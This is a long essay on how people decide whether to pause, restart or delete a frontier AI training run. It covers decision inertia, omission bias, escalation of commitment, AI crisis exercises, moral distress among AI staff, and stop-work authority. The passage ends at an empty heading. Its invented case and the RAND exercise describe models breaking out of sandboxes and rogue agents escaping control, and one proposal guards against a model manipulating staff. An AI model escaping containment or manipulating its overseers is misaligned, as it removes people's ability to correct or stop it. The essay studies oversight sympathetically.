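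Alison and colleagues studied 194 experienced responders from 14 agencies during a two-day exercise. In the scenario, two aeroplanes had crashed over a city, one into a residential tower and the other into a power station. Most of the teams sat in separate rooms and contacted each other through logged messages. On average, an agency sent 68 messages about its own affairs and only 33 that involved another agency. Requests for information (56 on average) outnumbered decisions (30) and actions (16).

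Five outside experts then picked six issues that the agencies needed to settle together. The researchers recorded whether each issue had a deadline, whether it involved more than two agencies, and whether the senior commanders had set a clear goal.

| Issue | Deadline | More than two agencies | Clear goal | Share of messages between agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing out resources | No | Yes | No | 19% |
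| Sorting casualties | No | Yes | No | 42% |
| Failure of communication channels | Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
| Evacuation from a smoke plume | Yes | Yes | No | 60% |
| Location of the reception centre | No | No | Yes | 59% |
| Handover to the local authority | No | No | Yes | 78% |

Alison and colleagues conclude that agencies turned inward and failed to act when an issue had no deadline, many agencies and no clear goal. The two issues with all three problems had the lowest shares. But there were only six issues, and the correlation between the number of problems and the number of messages between agencies was not statistically significant (r = −0.54, p = 0.27). The effect of a clear goal also cannot be separated from the effect of having fewer agencies, because only the two issues with a clear goal involved just two agencies. Neither of those issues had a deadline, so people can evidently cooperate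 without one if they know what they are trying to do.

The head of safety has all three problems. She doesn't have to decide by midnight, several other people are involved, and her job description doesn't say whether she may halt a run. If she behaved like the teams in the exercise, she would spend the evening asking her staff for more logs while the model kept running, which would be a missed stop.

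Real incidents show a similar pattern. Power and Alison, in *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*, interviewed 31 British police, fire and ambulance commanders, with an average of 24 years' service, about difficult decisions that would have been very hard to reverse. The commanders wanted to save lives but also to avoid causing harm, so they imagined what could go wrong if they sent people in, and then what could go wrong if they didn't. They said that experience and their responsibility as commanders gave them the confidence to act. However, they were describing incidents from memory, and those who had frozen and left the service were not interviewed.

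### Whether authority helps

Giving a decision to someone more powerful may not prevent inertia. In many laboratory experiments, people who feel powerful decide faster and are readier to act, but *Avoidant authority* (Shortland, McCusker and colleagues, 2023) found some evidence of the opposite among 234 American soldiers. Each soldier worked through eight simulated emergencies, five of them military, and made two decisions in each. One option made progress towards the goal, and the other avoided any action that might harm people. In each scenario, the researchers told the soldiers they were either a company commander or a battalion commander, who ranks higher.

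In the military scenarios, soldiers who felt more powerful were slightly more likely to choose the avoidant option. Feeling 20 points more powerful than usual on a 100-point scale raised the odds by about 15%. The effect did not appear in the other scenarios. Assigned rank did not significantly affect soldiers' choices, although they found decisions a little harder at the higher rank. These results are weak evidence that power makes people avoid action, and they do not support the idea that a senior person will be decisive.

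About 16% of the variation in soldiers' choices came from differences between scenarios, and almost none from differences between soldiers. If this holds elsewhere, a company would gain more by changing the situation in which people decide than by looking for an unusually brave head of safety.

Fear of blame may explain some of the avoidance. Shortland and colleagues describe a simulated counter-terrorism operation in which accountability led police officers to shift from saving lives towards protecting themselves and their careers. But Alison and colleagues review research suggesting that people work harder for a team when they are personally accountable for its results, and that they can hide in a large group when they are not. A company therefore has to make one person responsible for deciding without making her afraid that a mistaken pause will end her career.

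### Harm by doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by action as worse than equal harm caused by inaction. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* gives the example of parents who are reluctant to vaccinate their children, even though the disease is expected to do far more harm than the vaccine. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, participants rated 12 kinds of wrongdoing, committed either by acting or by failing to act. They judged the omission less wrong in 11 of them, and the result for marijuana use was borderline. For euthanasia, they proposed an average of 15 months in prison for the act and 10 for the omission. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* describes the bias as robust in medical decisions.

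It is less clear whether omission bias affects real choices. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* reports a laboratory experiment on generosity that found no omission effect in people's choices, though it may still affect how they judge others. The paper also cites an experiment by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban in which people were more likely to behave selfishly by letting a default stand when someone could punish them. Some people may do nothing because they expect less blame for it, whatever they privately think of the harm.

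Williams would not have called every such judgement a bias, but his view does not excuse the head of safety for letting the run continue. The run goes on unless somebody acts, so omission bias makes people more likely to let it continue when they should stop it. It also makes deletion less likely, because destroying the weights is about as active a choice as she could make. If a rule paused the run automatically, people would instead fear blame for restarting it. The bias would then favour caution, and might leave a safe run idle for too long.

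A common explanation for such avoidance is that people expect to regret acting. *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret*, a meta-analysis, found signs of publication bias in research on avoidance and regret. It also found no eligible studies of people who put off a choice, which is what the head of safety would be tempted to do.

### Continuing because of what it has cost

In escalation of commitment, people persist with a failing project partly because they have already spent so much on it or because they chose it themselves. In Staw's 1976 experiment, 240 students made investment decisions for an imaginary company and stuck most strongly to a failing choice when they had made it themselves.

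*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier experiment on escalation of commitment with 400 people online. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, and others learned that another manager had chosen. Everyone then saw how the divisions had performed and split another $20 million between them. When the chosen division had done badly, those who had chosen it gave it $8.4 million on average, compared with $7.0 million from those who had inherited the choice.

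People favoured their own failures somewhat, but both groups gave the failing division less than half the money and gave more to a division that had done well. These results only partly support Staw. Dhanda and colleagues also failed to replicate a 2007 study by Wong and Kwong, in which personal responsibility and the possibility of regret had made people escalate their commitment.

The company in the invented case has spent six weeks on its run, so we would expect escalation of commitment to make it miss another chance to stop. If the chief executive approved the run, he is more prone to this than the head of safety. This is a modest reason to let people who didn't approve the run decide whether to restart it.

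*The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* points out that continuing is not always a mistake. It depends on the reason. The money spent on the first six weeks can't be recovered, so it shouldn't affect the decision. But finishing a half-finished run costs less than starting a new one, and the chief executive may fairly say so. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* adds that people can abandon a good project too early, which here would be a false stop. It also notes that most experiments on escalation use hypothetical scenarios, and that almost none test personal responsibility with real consequences.

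### Stress and deadlines

*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of the available studies, found that acute stress did not change how often people preferred a small sum now to a larger one later, although several experiments have suggested that people under stress care more about immediate rewards.

Studies disagree about how stress affects risk-taking. *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* lists earlier experiments in which stressed people gambled more, gambled less or didn't change, and suggests that crude measures of risk-taking explain some of the disagreement. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* finds that studies also disagree about whether stress affects men and women differently. Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues (2014), in *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity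 aversion*, tested 75 healthy young people with lotteries. Stress affected their choices when they knew the odds, but not their dislike of unknown odds, which are the kind the head of safety faces.

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2024) found in *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?* that stressed men chose fewer options with good long-term rewards. They stressed the men with a cold-water test and by making them sing, which is very different from deciding what to do with a frontier AI system. Stress alone doesn't clearly predict any particular error in the hypothetical case.

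Time pressure has somewhat more consistent effects. According to research that Alison and colleagues review, people with a deadline consider fewer options, take more risks and are more likely to make a choice at all, though their choices aren't always more accurate. Skilled people cope by recognising a familiar pattern, while less skilled people fall back on faulty shortcuts.

This predicts that someone short of time may rush into an irreversible act. If the head of safety were told that the model would escape in ten minutes, she might delete the weights without thinking of disconnecting the network. People may put off a decision that has no deadline and rush one that has a very short deadline, so it makes sense to set a deadline for deciding whether to pause a model and to allow plenty of time for deciding whether to delete it.

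### Soldiers, students and executives

Emergency commanders are probably the best available comparison for the head of safety. They have formal responsibility and poor information, and people's lives depend on their decisions. But they have long experience of similar incidents. Expert firefighters, for example, often recognise a situation and take the first option that seems good enough. Nobody has decades of practice with frontier systems that break out of sandboxes. Shortland and colleagues suggest that expertise did little to help the soldiers they studied, because people facing a least-worst decision have usually never seen one like it. If so, AI executives may hesitate even more than commanders.

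Unlike a commander at a fire, the head of safety also has to work out whether there is an emergency at all, which gives her another respectable reason to wait for more information.

A fire chief gains nothing by letting a building burn, while an AI executive may lose customers and investors by stopping a training run. This makes a company more likely than a fire service to let a danger continue. But people who found AI companies may be more willing than career officers to take drastic action. We can't tell from the studies of soldiers and emergency crews which difference matters more.

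Students and online participants are the weakest substitutes for the people who would make these decisions. An experiment with imaginary money can show that a tendency exists, but it provides little evidence of how strong the tendency would be in someone whose reputation depends on the project.

### Exercises about AI crises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour simulated AI crisis that the research organisation RAND ran four times with officials and analysts, beginning in spring 2025. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that had spread around the world and were outside anyone's control.

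The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to deter China from further action if it had attacked, but wanted its help with containment if an AI agent had gone rogue. They could hardly do both, so confidently blaming the wrong one could have been disastrous. Some looked for measures that would make sense either way, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

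In all four runs the players wanted to shut down infected systems, but they doubted the government could do it and didn't know which systems to shut down first. They also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. These groups leaned towards action more than the emergency commanders did, perhaps because people had already died in the scenario. The players also only had to recommend measures to a president, which is easier than carrying them out.

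A second set of exercises produced more hesitation. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks.

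In the story, the government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure. One would expect escalation of commitment here. The story's second half introduced a competing model with open weights and few safeguards, and the officials lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a scenario closer to the invented case, with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference appeared later in the scenario. Such exercises are more useful for showing what people would need in a crisis than for predicting what executives would do, since the players in RAND's exercises were mostly officials and policy analysts. Of the 50 players in the four American runs, only 17 were current or former officials.

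### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet satellite system that watched for American missiles. According to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were tense. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded, and the system reported one American missile and then several more.

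Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report to his superiors. He could not launch anything himself, and people above him would decide whether to retaliate. He could report that an attack had begun, which he was sure nobody would have criticised, or he could treat the warning as a false alarm. He had only minutes to decide, and he judged the warning false.

Petrov was right. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as a launch, and the software that should have filtered out such reflections had failed. He said later that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". His superiors questioned him intensely and praised him at first, but later reprimanded him over his paperwork and moved him to another post. He believed the faults in the system had embarrassed senior officers and scientists.

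People often cite Petrov as proof that one person's judgement can save the world. It may have done so that night, although nobody knows what his superiors would have decided if he had reported an attack. But one success says little about how reliable such judgement is. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that officers like Petrov judge alarms correctly 95% of the time or only 50% of the time. After one correct call, the probability that they are the reliable kind is

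0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 66%

Ten correct calls in a row would raise it above 99%, but no officer has faced ten such decisions. We also hear about Petrov because he was right. If the missiles had been real, the same gut feeling would have led him to dismiss them.

Petrov's case is also a poor guide for the head of safety, because for him caution meant holding back. The irreversible act was a nuclear launch, and he made one less likely by reporting the alert as a false alarm. If the head of safety holds back, the run continues, and the harm may become permanent while she waits. Petrov's example supports her if she refuses to delete the weights on thin evidence, but not if she ignores the alarm.

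### What seems to help

Having a clear goal and making someone responsible for it probably helps. In the aeroplane exercise, the senior commanders agreed to open a humanitarian centre and told the local authority to organise it. The local authority took charge and coordinated with the police. The commanders set no such goal for casualties or resources, and on those issues the agencies mostly asked for information. This fits common sense, but the evidence comes from one exercise in which nobody deliberately varied the conditions.

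Other research also supports fixing rules in advance. Power and Alison cite work by the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer on plans of the form "if Y happens, do X", which tell people how to pursue a goal in different circumstances. Publicly stated stopping points also put pressure on people to abandon a failing project, according to *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*. The European officials asked for agreed thresholds after struggling without them, but they did not replay the crisis with thresholds in place to see whether they would do better.

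A rule also has to cover the event that actually happens. One that mentioned only stolen weights would not have helped on Friday night. A deadline could serve as a fallback for events nobody foresaw, so that the run pauses if she has not found a good reason to continue within an hour.

Rehearsal may also help, though the evidence is incomplete. Commanders credit their experience, but Power and Alison say researchers still need to find out whether training people to expect such trade-offs makes them decide faster. Medical incident commanders interviewed for *Prehospital major incident management* felt lonely and exposed when they had to make life-and-death decisions by themselves, and one recalled having "no one to ask". A drill can establish whom to call, though it can't remove that feeling. It can also reveal practical gaps, as when the American players realised they didn't know how to shut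 anything down. An AI company could check for such gaps by pausing a harmless run one evening without warning and timing how long it took.

An assigned critic has the job of arguing against a decision a group or leader is about to make. None of the experiments and exercises described here tested one, so the case for a critic in this situation rests on reasoning. A critic might have asked Friday's decision-makers why they were sure the files were harmless, or whether deletion would destroy the evidence. But someone already stuck weighing the harms of acting against those of waiting doesn't need more harms to consider. It would be safer to pause the run first, then bring in the critic to argue against both deleting the weights and restarting.

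## Moral distress among people who build AI

Suppose the head of safety has paused the run, and the chief executive orders the engineer to restart it. The engineer thinks restarting is wrong but obeys, because he expects to lose his job if he refuses. The strain he then feels is moral distress. It matters here because people under this strain may stop objecting or leave, and because what troubles them may be a real fault in the system. Studies of AI workers describe something similar, though most are small and few of their participants are known to work at frontier companies.

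### What counts as moral distress

The American philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in a 1984 book about nursing. A nurse experiences it when she knows what is right, but the hospital's rules or hierarchy make it nearly impossible to do. For instance, a doctor may order her to continue a painful treatment that she is sure will not help a dying patient. Jameton distinguished moral distress from being unsure which values apply to a case and from having two duties that conflict.

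The word "nearly" matters because the nurse and the engineer could both refuse, though each would face consequences. But an employer who punishes people for refusing can't fairly complain when nobody does.

The philosopher Carina Fourie argued in 2015 that the definition of moral distress should be widened to include the strain of conflicting duties, and others have added uncertainty. *Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025) uses a related term from management research, moral stress, which means anxiety about whether one can meet one's moral obligations. The term covers choices between two right options or two wrong ones, as well as choices that somebody else blocks.

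The wider definition of moral distress fits the head of safety, who doesn't know on Friday night what the right decision is, while the engineer thinks he knows. A company would have to help them differently, because she needs information and he needs either authority or a manager with authority who will listen to him. That is a reason to distinguish the two kinds of strain, even if both deserve to be called moral distress.

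Moral distress also overlaps with several other conditions.

| Condition | What it involves | An example from the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Moral distress | Judging what is right and being unable to do it | The engineer restarts a run that he thinks should stay paused |
| Moral injury | Lasting harm after doing, allowing or witnessing something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs | The run disables a hospital's computers, a patient dies, and years later he still can't forgive himself |
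| Burnout | Exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of achieving little, after long stress at work | After a year of night shifts he no longer cares what the monitor flags |
| Ordinary anxiety | Worry, which need not involve any moral judgement | He lies awake wondering whether the company will dismiss him |

Hospitals measure moral distress with questionnaires. One of the best known, the Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals, lists 27 situations, such as continuing aggressive treatment because a family insists on it. Staff rate how often each situation happens to them and how much it distresses them, both from 0 to 4. The two ratings are multiplied for each situation and the results are added, giving a total score between 0 and 432.

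Multiplying the two ratings gives the same score to a rare situation that causes severe distress (1 × 4) and a constant one that causes hardly any (4 × 1), though the rare and severe kind may matter more at AI companies. The score also reflects only how people feel, so a nurse who is wrong about the treatment can score as high as one who is right.

No published study appears to have measured moral distress at a frontier AI company with a validated scale (one tested for accuracy). The evidence so far comes from observation, interviews, one informal survey and public statements. Researchers could adapt an existing scale for AI staff, with items such as watching a manager cut a safety test short to meet a launch date.

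### An ethics toolkit in a city government

Rattay and colleagues studied a technical team in a large European city that had adopted an ethics toolkit. One researcher joined the city's technical teams in person for five weeks and attended meetings online for about three months before and after. The researchers held 13 formal interviews and observed 30 team meetings.

The toolkit was mainly a workshop in which a team stated its project's purpose, connected the project to the city's published values, scored itself on each value, and chose ways to reduce the risks. It made people notice problems. One team had built software to measure the usable width of pavements for wheelchair users, then realised that the city could also use it to fine people for badly parked bicycles and misplaced flowerpots. The team was also designing a route planner for people with limited mobility. One member worried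 that the app would take pressure off the departments that ought to be fixing the streets, and the team had no power over those departments.

The team chose one member, whom the researchers call Nadine, as its "Ethics Owner" to keep the process going. She turned ideas from the workshops into tasks on the team's list, since nobody would have worked on them otherwise. Her colleagues appreciated this, but she disliked the title and said it felt "heavy". Rattay and colleagues think the arrangement concentrated moral stress on her because she ended up making moral decisions for everyone.

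Her colleagues were kind and used to reviewing each other's work, which relieved some of the stress. The team got less help from the rest of the organisation. After the release of ChatGPT, other departments wanted the team to build something with the new technology, often without knowing what. The city's lawyers dealt with projects that broke the rules, but it was nobody's job to deal with a project that met every rule and still seemed like a bad idea. The team felt responsible for raising such doubts but had no authority to settle them.

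The study covered only one team, which was unusually willing and asked the researchers to point out its mistakes. The researchers had no similar team without a toolkit for comparison, and they identified moral stress by interpreting their notes and interviews rather than by measuring it, so the study can't show how much of the stress came from the toolkit. But it found that people can feel moral stress about pavements and route planners, so distress among AI staff is not in itself a sign that a system is dangerous.

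### Ethics staff and engineers

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies, and on observations of industry workshops and training programmes. Many companies had announced ethical commitments without changing how they worked, so their ethics staff had to bring about the change themselves through persuasion and diplomacy. The companies rewarded frequent new products, while the benefits of ethics work were hard to measure. Staff who pressed for change took a personal risk, which was especially damaging to people from marginalised backgrounds.

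There may now be fewer people in ethics roles to interview. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig reports that ethics-focused roles fell from 58% of "responsible tech" jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical compliance jobs grew very quickly. The total number of jobs also changed, so the number of ethics jobs may have fallen much less steeply than their share.

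According to the University of Manchester's announcement *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), a team led by Alessia Vlasceanu interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could easily name risks in their systems, and many described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to add. They blamed deadlines, box-ticking and rewards for speed, and said raising concerns could damage their careers. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency", which closely resembles what Jameton described in nurses. The announcement does not give the number of interviews, and the team plans a larger survey to test the findings.

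The Manchester findings mainly concern what stopped the engineers from acting. Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, also describes how being stopped affects people. She interviewed nine AI practitioners for a dissertation on bias, and several brought up what she calls "ethical fatigue", the exhaustion of defending fairness to colleagues who care mostly about output. One was tired of raising it in meetings that always ended with targets and deadlines. Another said that becoming "the conscience in the room" felt "heavy", the word Nadine used. Women and members of racial minorities described more strain, partly because colleagues expected them to speak for everyone missing from the room.

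These studies found much the same thing using different methods in different workplaces, which is some reason to believe it. But people with a grievance may be more willing to give an interview, and an interview gives only one side of a disagreement. An engineer whose manager rejected a safeguard may have been right, or the safeguard may have been expensive and useless, and the interviews don't show which was more common.

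The concerns in these studies were also mostly about unfair or unexplained decisions by AI systems, not about catastrophe. People who believe their work could help to kill everyone might feel much more distress, or they might find the danger too abstract to worry about much.

### A survey of people who work on catastrophic risks

Some figures on this come from Spencer Greenberg, the founder of ClearerThinking.org, whose team surveyed people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. He described the results in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, recorded in June 2026. Of those who answered:

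- 68% had trouble switching off from work;
- 60% had imposter syndrome, the fear of not being good enough for one's job;
- 59% had some experience of burnout;
- 56% felt guilt;
- 54% felt anxiety or worry.

The typical respondent reported six problems. Just over half said these problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. According to *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, 32% were lonely or isolated and 29% felt hopeless or depressed, but Greenberg thinks very few had a clinical disorder.

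Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, and Rodriguez (2026), who interviewed Greenberg, gives the total as about 80. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. In introducing the results, Greenberg doesn't explain how his team found these people. Those under strain may have been more willing to answer a survey about it. Even if the 80 had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 45% would be about 11 percentage points.

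We also can't tell from the survey how many people had moral distress. Guilt is the closest measure, but the interview suggests that many people feel guilty about taking a weekend off, which has nothing to do with an employer overruling them. The published percentages don't show how the answers of people in AI safety differed from those of people working on factory farming, or how many respondents worked at an AI company.

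One objection is that these rates are ordinary for ambitious young people in insecure jobs. When the journal *Nature* surveyed about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers in 2020, 51% said they had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. A meta-analysis covering more than 15,000 PhD students found that 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17% of anxiety. Hardly any of these people believed that their research might end the world. People who build AI may also attribute their unhappiness to the importance of their work because that is more flattering than blaming long hours and competition for status.

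Defenders of the survey reply that academics have low pay and too few permanent jobs. AI safety is comparatively well funded, so if its workers are equally unhappy, something else must be the cause, and the danger itself is an obvious candidate. This reply would be good if AI safety jobs were secure, but many people in the field move between fellowships and grants that last only a few months.

The comparison can't establish what causes the strain, and the questions don't match well, since considering "cutting back or leaving" is a lower bar than considering leaving for the sake of one's mental health. The objection weakens the claim that working on catastrophic risk is uniquely harmful, but it doesn't show that the strain is mild, because academia may be a bad place to work too.

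### People who left and people who stayed

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a two-page letter. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* quotes his warning that "the world is in peril" and his complaint of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". The complaint sounds like moral distress, but in the quoted passages he doesn't name a decision he thought wrong or a person who stopped him from changing it. AI was also only one of several connected crises that worried him.

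Other people left AI companies in the same week. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and argued that the company was giving itself strong incentives to break its own rules. Two co-founders of xAI left with friendly farewells. These departures are weak evidence of moral distress, because only some of the people who left complained of anything like it, though Tech Brew treats the departures as a sign of a wider ethical problem.

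Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were caught in a race because they believed no rival would be as careful. He urged other researchers to ask themselves whether to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or to call for different conditions.

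Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making it reliably act as people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

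Hubinger shouldn't be counted as a case of moral distress. He reported a belief about the world, not a feeling, and as far as Nolan reports, he didn't say that anyone had prevented him from acting on it. He may think he can do more good inside the company than outside it. Coxon, too, mostly described what the companies were doing wrong rather than how he felt. The two men seem to agree about the danger but disagree about what to do, so we can't tell from an employee's fear of extinction whether he feels trapped.

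These statements are still valuable as testimony. Coxon had worked at both companies and could compare them, and Hubinger's remarks are more credible because they are unlikely to have helped his employer, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the statements can't show how common such views are, because most employees have published nothing, including those who left quietly and those who feel fine. People who explain a resignation afterward may also give a tidier reason than they had at the time. The statements also don't establish whether resigning was right.

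### Giving the decision to somebody else

One way to spare the person closest to a terrible decision is to have somebody else make it. Hospitals planned to do this in 2020, when they feared running out of ventilators. Robert Truog, Christine Mitchell and George Daley argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a separate triage committee should decide which patients got one. Doctors at the bedside could then go on doing their best for their own patients, and no single doctor would bear the burden of choosing.

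There is little evidence on whether triage teams reduce clinicians' distress. American hospitals seldom had to use their formal plans for rationing ventilators. Catherine Butler and colleagues interviewed about 60 American clinicians in 2020, who described many shortages that arose well before a hospital would declare a crisis. The clinicians had to adapt their care themselves, without a committee. In a later study in Washington State, triage team members who rehearsed the job struggled with missing information and found it hard to judge only a patient's chance of survival and ignore everything else they knew. Neither study compared clinicians' distress with and without a triage team.

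A triage committee could also make one kind of distress worse. A doctor who disagrees with the committee but must take her patient off the ventilator anyway is in the position Jameton described. The committee has spared her the dilemma but given her an order she thinks is wrong. Whether she is better off probably depends on how often she would disagree and whether she trusts the committee.

The same would be true at an AI company. If the board's safety committee decided whether to restart the run, the head of safety would be less likely to blame herself for a bad result. The engineer would still have to carry out the decision. He might accept an order from the committee more easily than one from the chief executive, because the committee isn't responsible for the schedule, but only if he believes its members were told what he saw on his console.

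Nadine's experience suggests that a company also risks moving the burden without reducing it. Her teammates had less to worry about because she did the worrying. A triage team has several members, who can share the work and take turns. A company with a single safety officer on call every night would repeat the city's mistake with much higher stakes.

Separate decision-makers therefore seem worth trying for decisions a company can plan for, such as whether to restart after a pause, though more for their independence than for any proven benefit to mental health. They are less suitable for the first few minutes of an emergency, when the person at the console may be the only one who knows something is wrong.

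### Distress as a harm and as a warning

Greenberg compares fear to an alarm, which is useful for short bursts of action but damaging if it never stops. He suggests that people imagine a dial that controls their fear and ask where they would set it. Most would presumably turn it down, though not to zero. This is sensible advice for someone who reads alarming news about AI every night and can't act on it until morning.

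It is less adequate for the engineer. If he is distressed because his company ignored a fault, reducing his distress would not fix the fault. Vlasceanu draws a similar conclusion from her interviews. She thinks companies have to change engineers' working conditions, and that more training for individual engineers won't be enough.

Rattay and colleagues go further and treat moral stress as unavoidable for people who take ethics seriously, and as a sign of growth rather than failure. They want organisations to acknowledge it, for example by holding sessions where staff can talk about how the work affects them. People may well be reassured to learn that discomfort doesn't mean they are doing something wrong. But a manager could misuse the idea by telling the engineer that his distress is a sign of growth instead of looking at the files.

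How seriously should a company take distress as a warning? Suppose that 10% of projects have a serious hidden fault. Staff become distressed about 60% of the faulty projects and 20% of the sound ones. These numbers are invented. The probability that a project is faulty, given that its staff are distressed, is then

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

If the staff are not distressed, the probability of a fault is about 5%. In this example, a fault is five times as likely when they are distressed, so it would be foolish to ignore their distress. But three out of four alarms would still be false, so distress is enough to justify an inquiry, and perhaps a short pause, but nowhere near enough to justify deleting the weights.

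Now suppose the company runs a wellbeing programme that halves the rate of distress on both kinds of project. When a team is distressed, the chance of a fault is still 25%, but staff now become distressed about only 30% of faulty projects. Employees are happier, but the company misses more faults unless it also gives people a way to report a concern before it upsets them. If the most troubled people leave, average distress also falls and the company misses more faults, but managers may wrongly conclude that the work has become safer.

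Rattay and colleagues cite research on nurses and managers in which moral stress led them to avoid situations that raised moral questions, make worse decisions or change jobs. An AI company would be less safe if the people who are supposed to notice danger reacted this way. According to Rodriguez, some people in Greenberg's survey became less anxious once they started doing something concrete about the problem. This fits the idea that being unable to act is a large part of the strain, though work can also comfort people without making anyone safer.

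So a company should try to reduce distress mainly by addressing its causes. It could let the engineer send his objection to the board's committee without going through the chief executive, and require the committee to give him an answer from someone who had examined the files. A good explanation might reassure him if he was wrong. If he was right, the committee would learn that the run should already have been stopped, while there was still time to pause it.

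## Who should hold the power to stop a system

An objection like the engineer's protects people only if somebody who hears it can stop the run in time. A company could give that power to one named person, to anyone who works on the system, to several people who must agree, or to an outsider. It could also have the run stop automatically when a measurement passes a set limit. Older industries have used all five arrangements, and each has failed at least once. The best choice depends largely on how damaging a mistaken stop would be. It also depends on who must prove what, because a right to object does little good if the objector must first prove that disaster is coming.

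### One named person

US law makes the pilot in command of a passenger aircraft responsible for the flight and gives her the final say over it. She can turn back without first getting others to agree, and it is clear afterwards that the decision was hers.

In *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Adobe's head of AI governance argues that ethics officers and councils at most large companies can flag a harmful model, but the power to shut it down belongs to someone whose main job is to ship products. At Adobe, every AI system has a named owner, and the committee above those owners reports to security instead of the product teams. The claim about other companies rests on one insider's impressions, but it is still sensible to ask whether the person who can stop a model knows that this is her job, and whether she could do it when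 it upset a colleague's schedule, questions the head of safety in the invented case can't answer.

One person can also be wrong, and the people around her may defer to her. At Tenerife in 1977, the captain of a KLM jumbo jet began his take-off in fog without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether another aircraft was still on the runway. The captain dismissed the question, the engineer didn't insist, and 583 people died in the collision. Airlines responded by training junior crew members to challenge their captains, but left the captains in command.

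### Anyone involved

A worker on a Toyota assembly line who spots a fault can pull the andon cord. The first pull calls a team leader, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem before the car leaves the workstation. Most pulls therefore disrupt production very little. Nobody may punish a worker for pulling the cord, and Rosenbacke and colleagues think anyone who says no to an AI project needs the same protection.

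American rules for offshore oil and gas give everyone on an installation a similar power, called stop-work authority, when danger is imminent. The others must obey at once. Only one designated person can restart the work, and the company must document that decision. This makes work easier to stop than to restart, which seems right when the work can kill people.

People who have the power to stop a system may not use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig already had the authority to stop a job when the well blew out in April 2010 and killed eleven of them. Federal investigators later listed the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings among the causes. The crew had a schedule to keep, and like the emergency commanders who hesitated in exercises, they had no single moment when stopping was obviously right.

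*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes stop-work authority for an imagined US government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. Any member of the technical staff could have a training run halted by contacting a duty officer. The officer would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who requested the halt might have to justify it in a report within about an hour. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, ending with the board.

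Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that somebody could use this power to sabotage the project, but thinks the one-hour limit would reduce that risk. That seems right, since the project would lose about 4% of its computing time if a saboteur stopped a run for an hour every day, and colleagues would soon notice. The project could instead let staff only request a pause, but a dangerous model might do something irreversible while a manager read the request. The reliance on a duty officer is a weaker point. If he doesn't answer his phone and nobody else can carry out the halt, nobody can stop the run, so he would need a deputy.

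### Several who must agree

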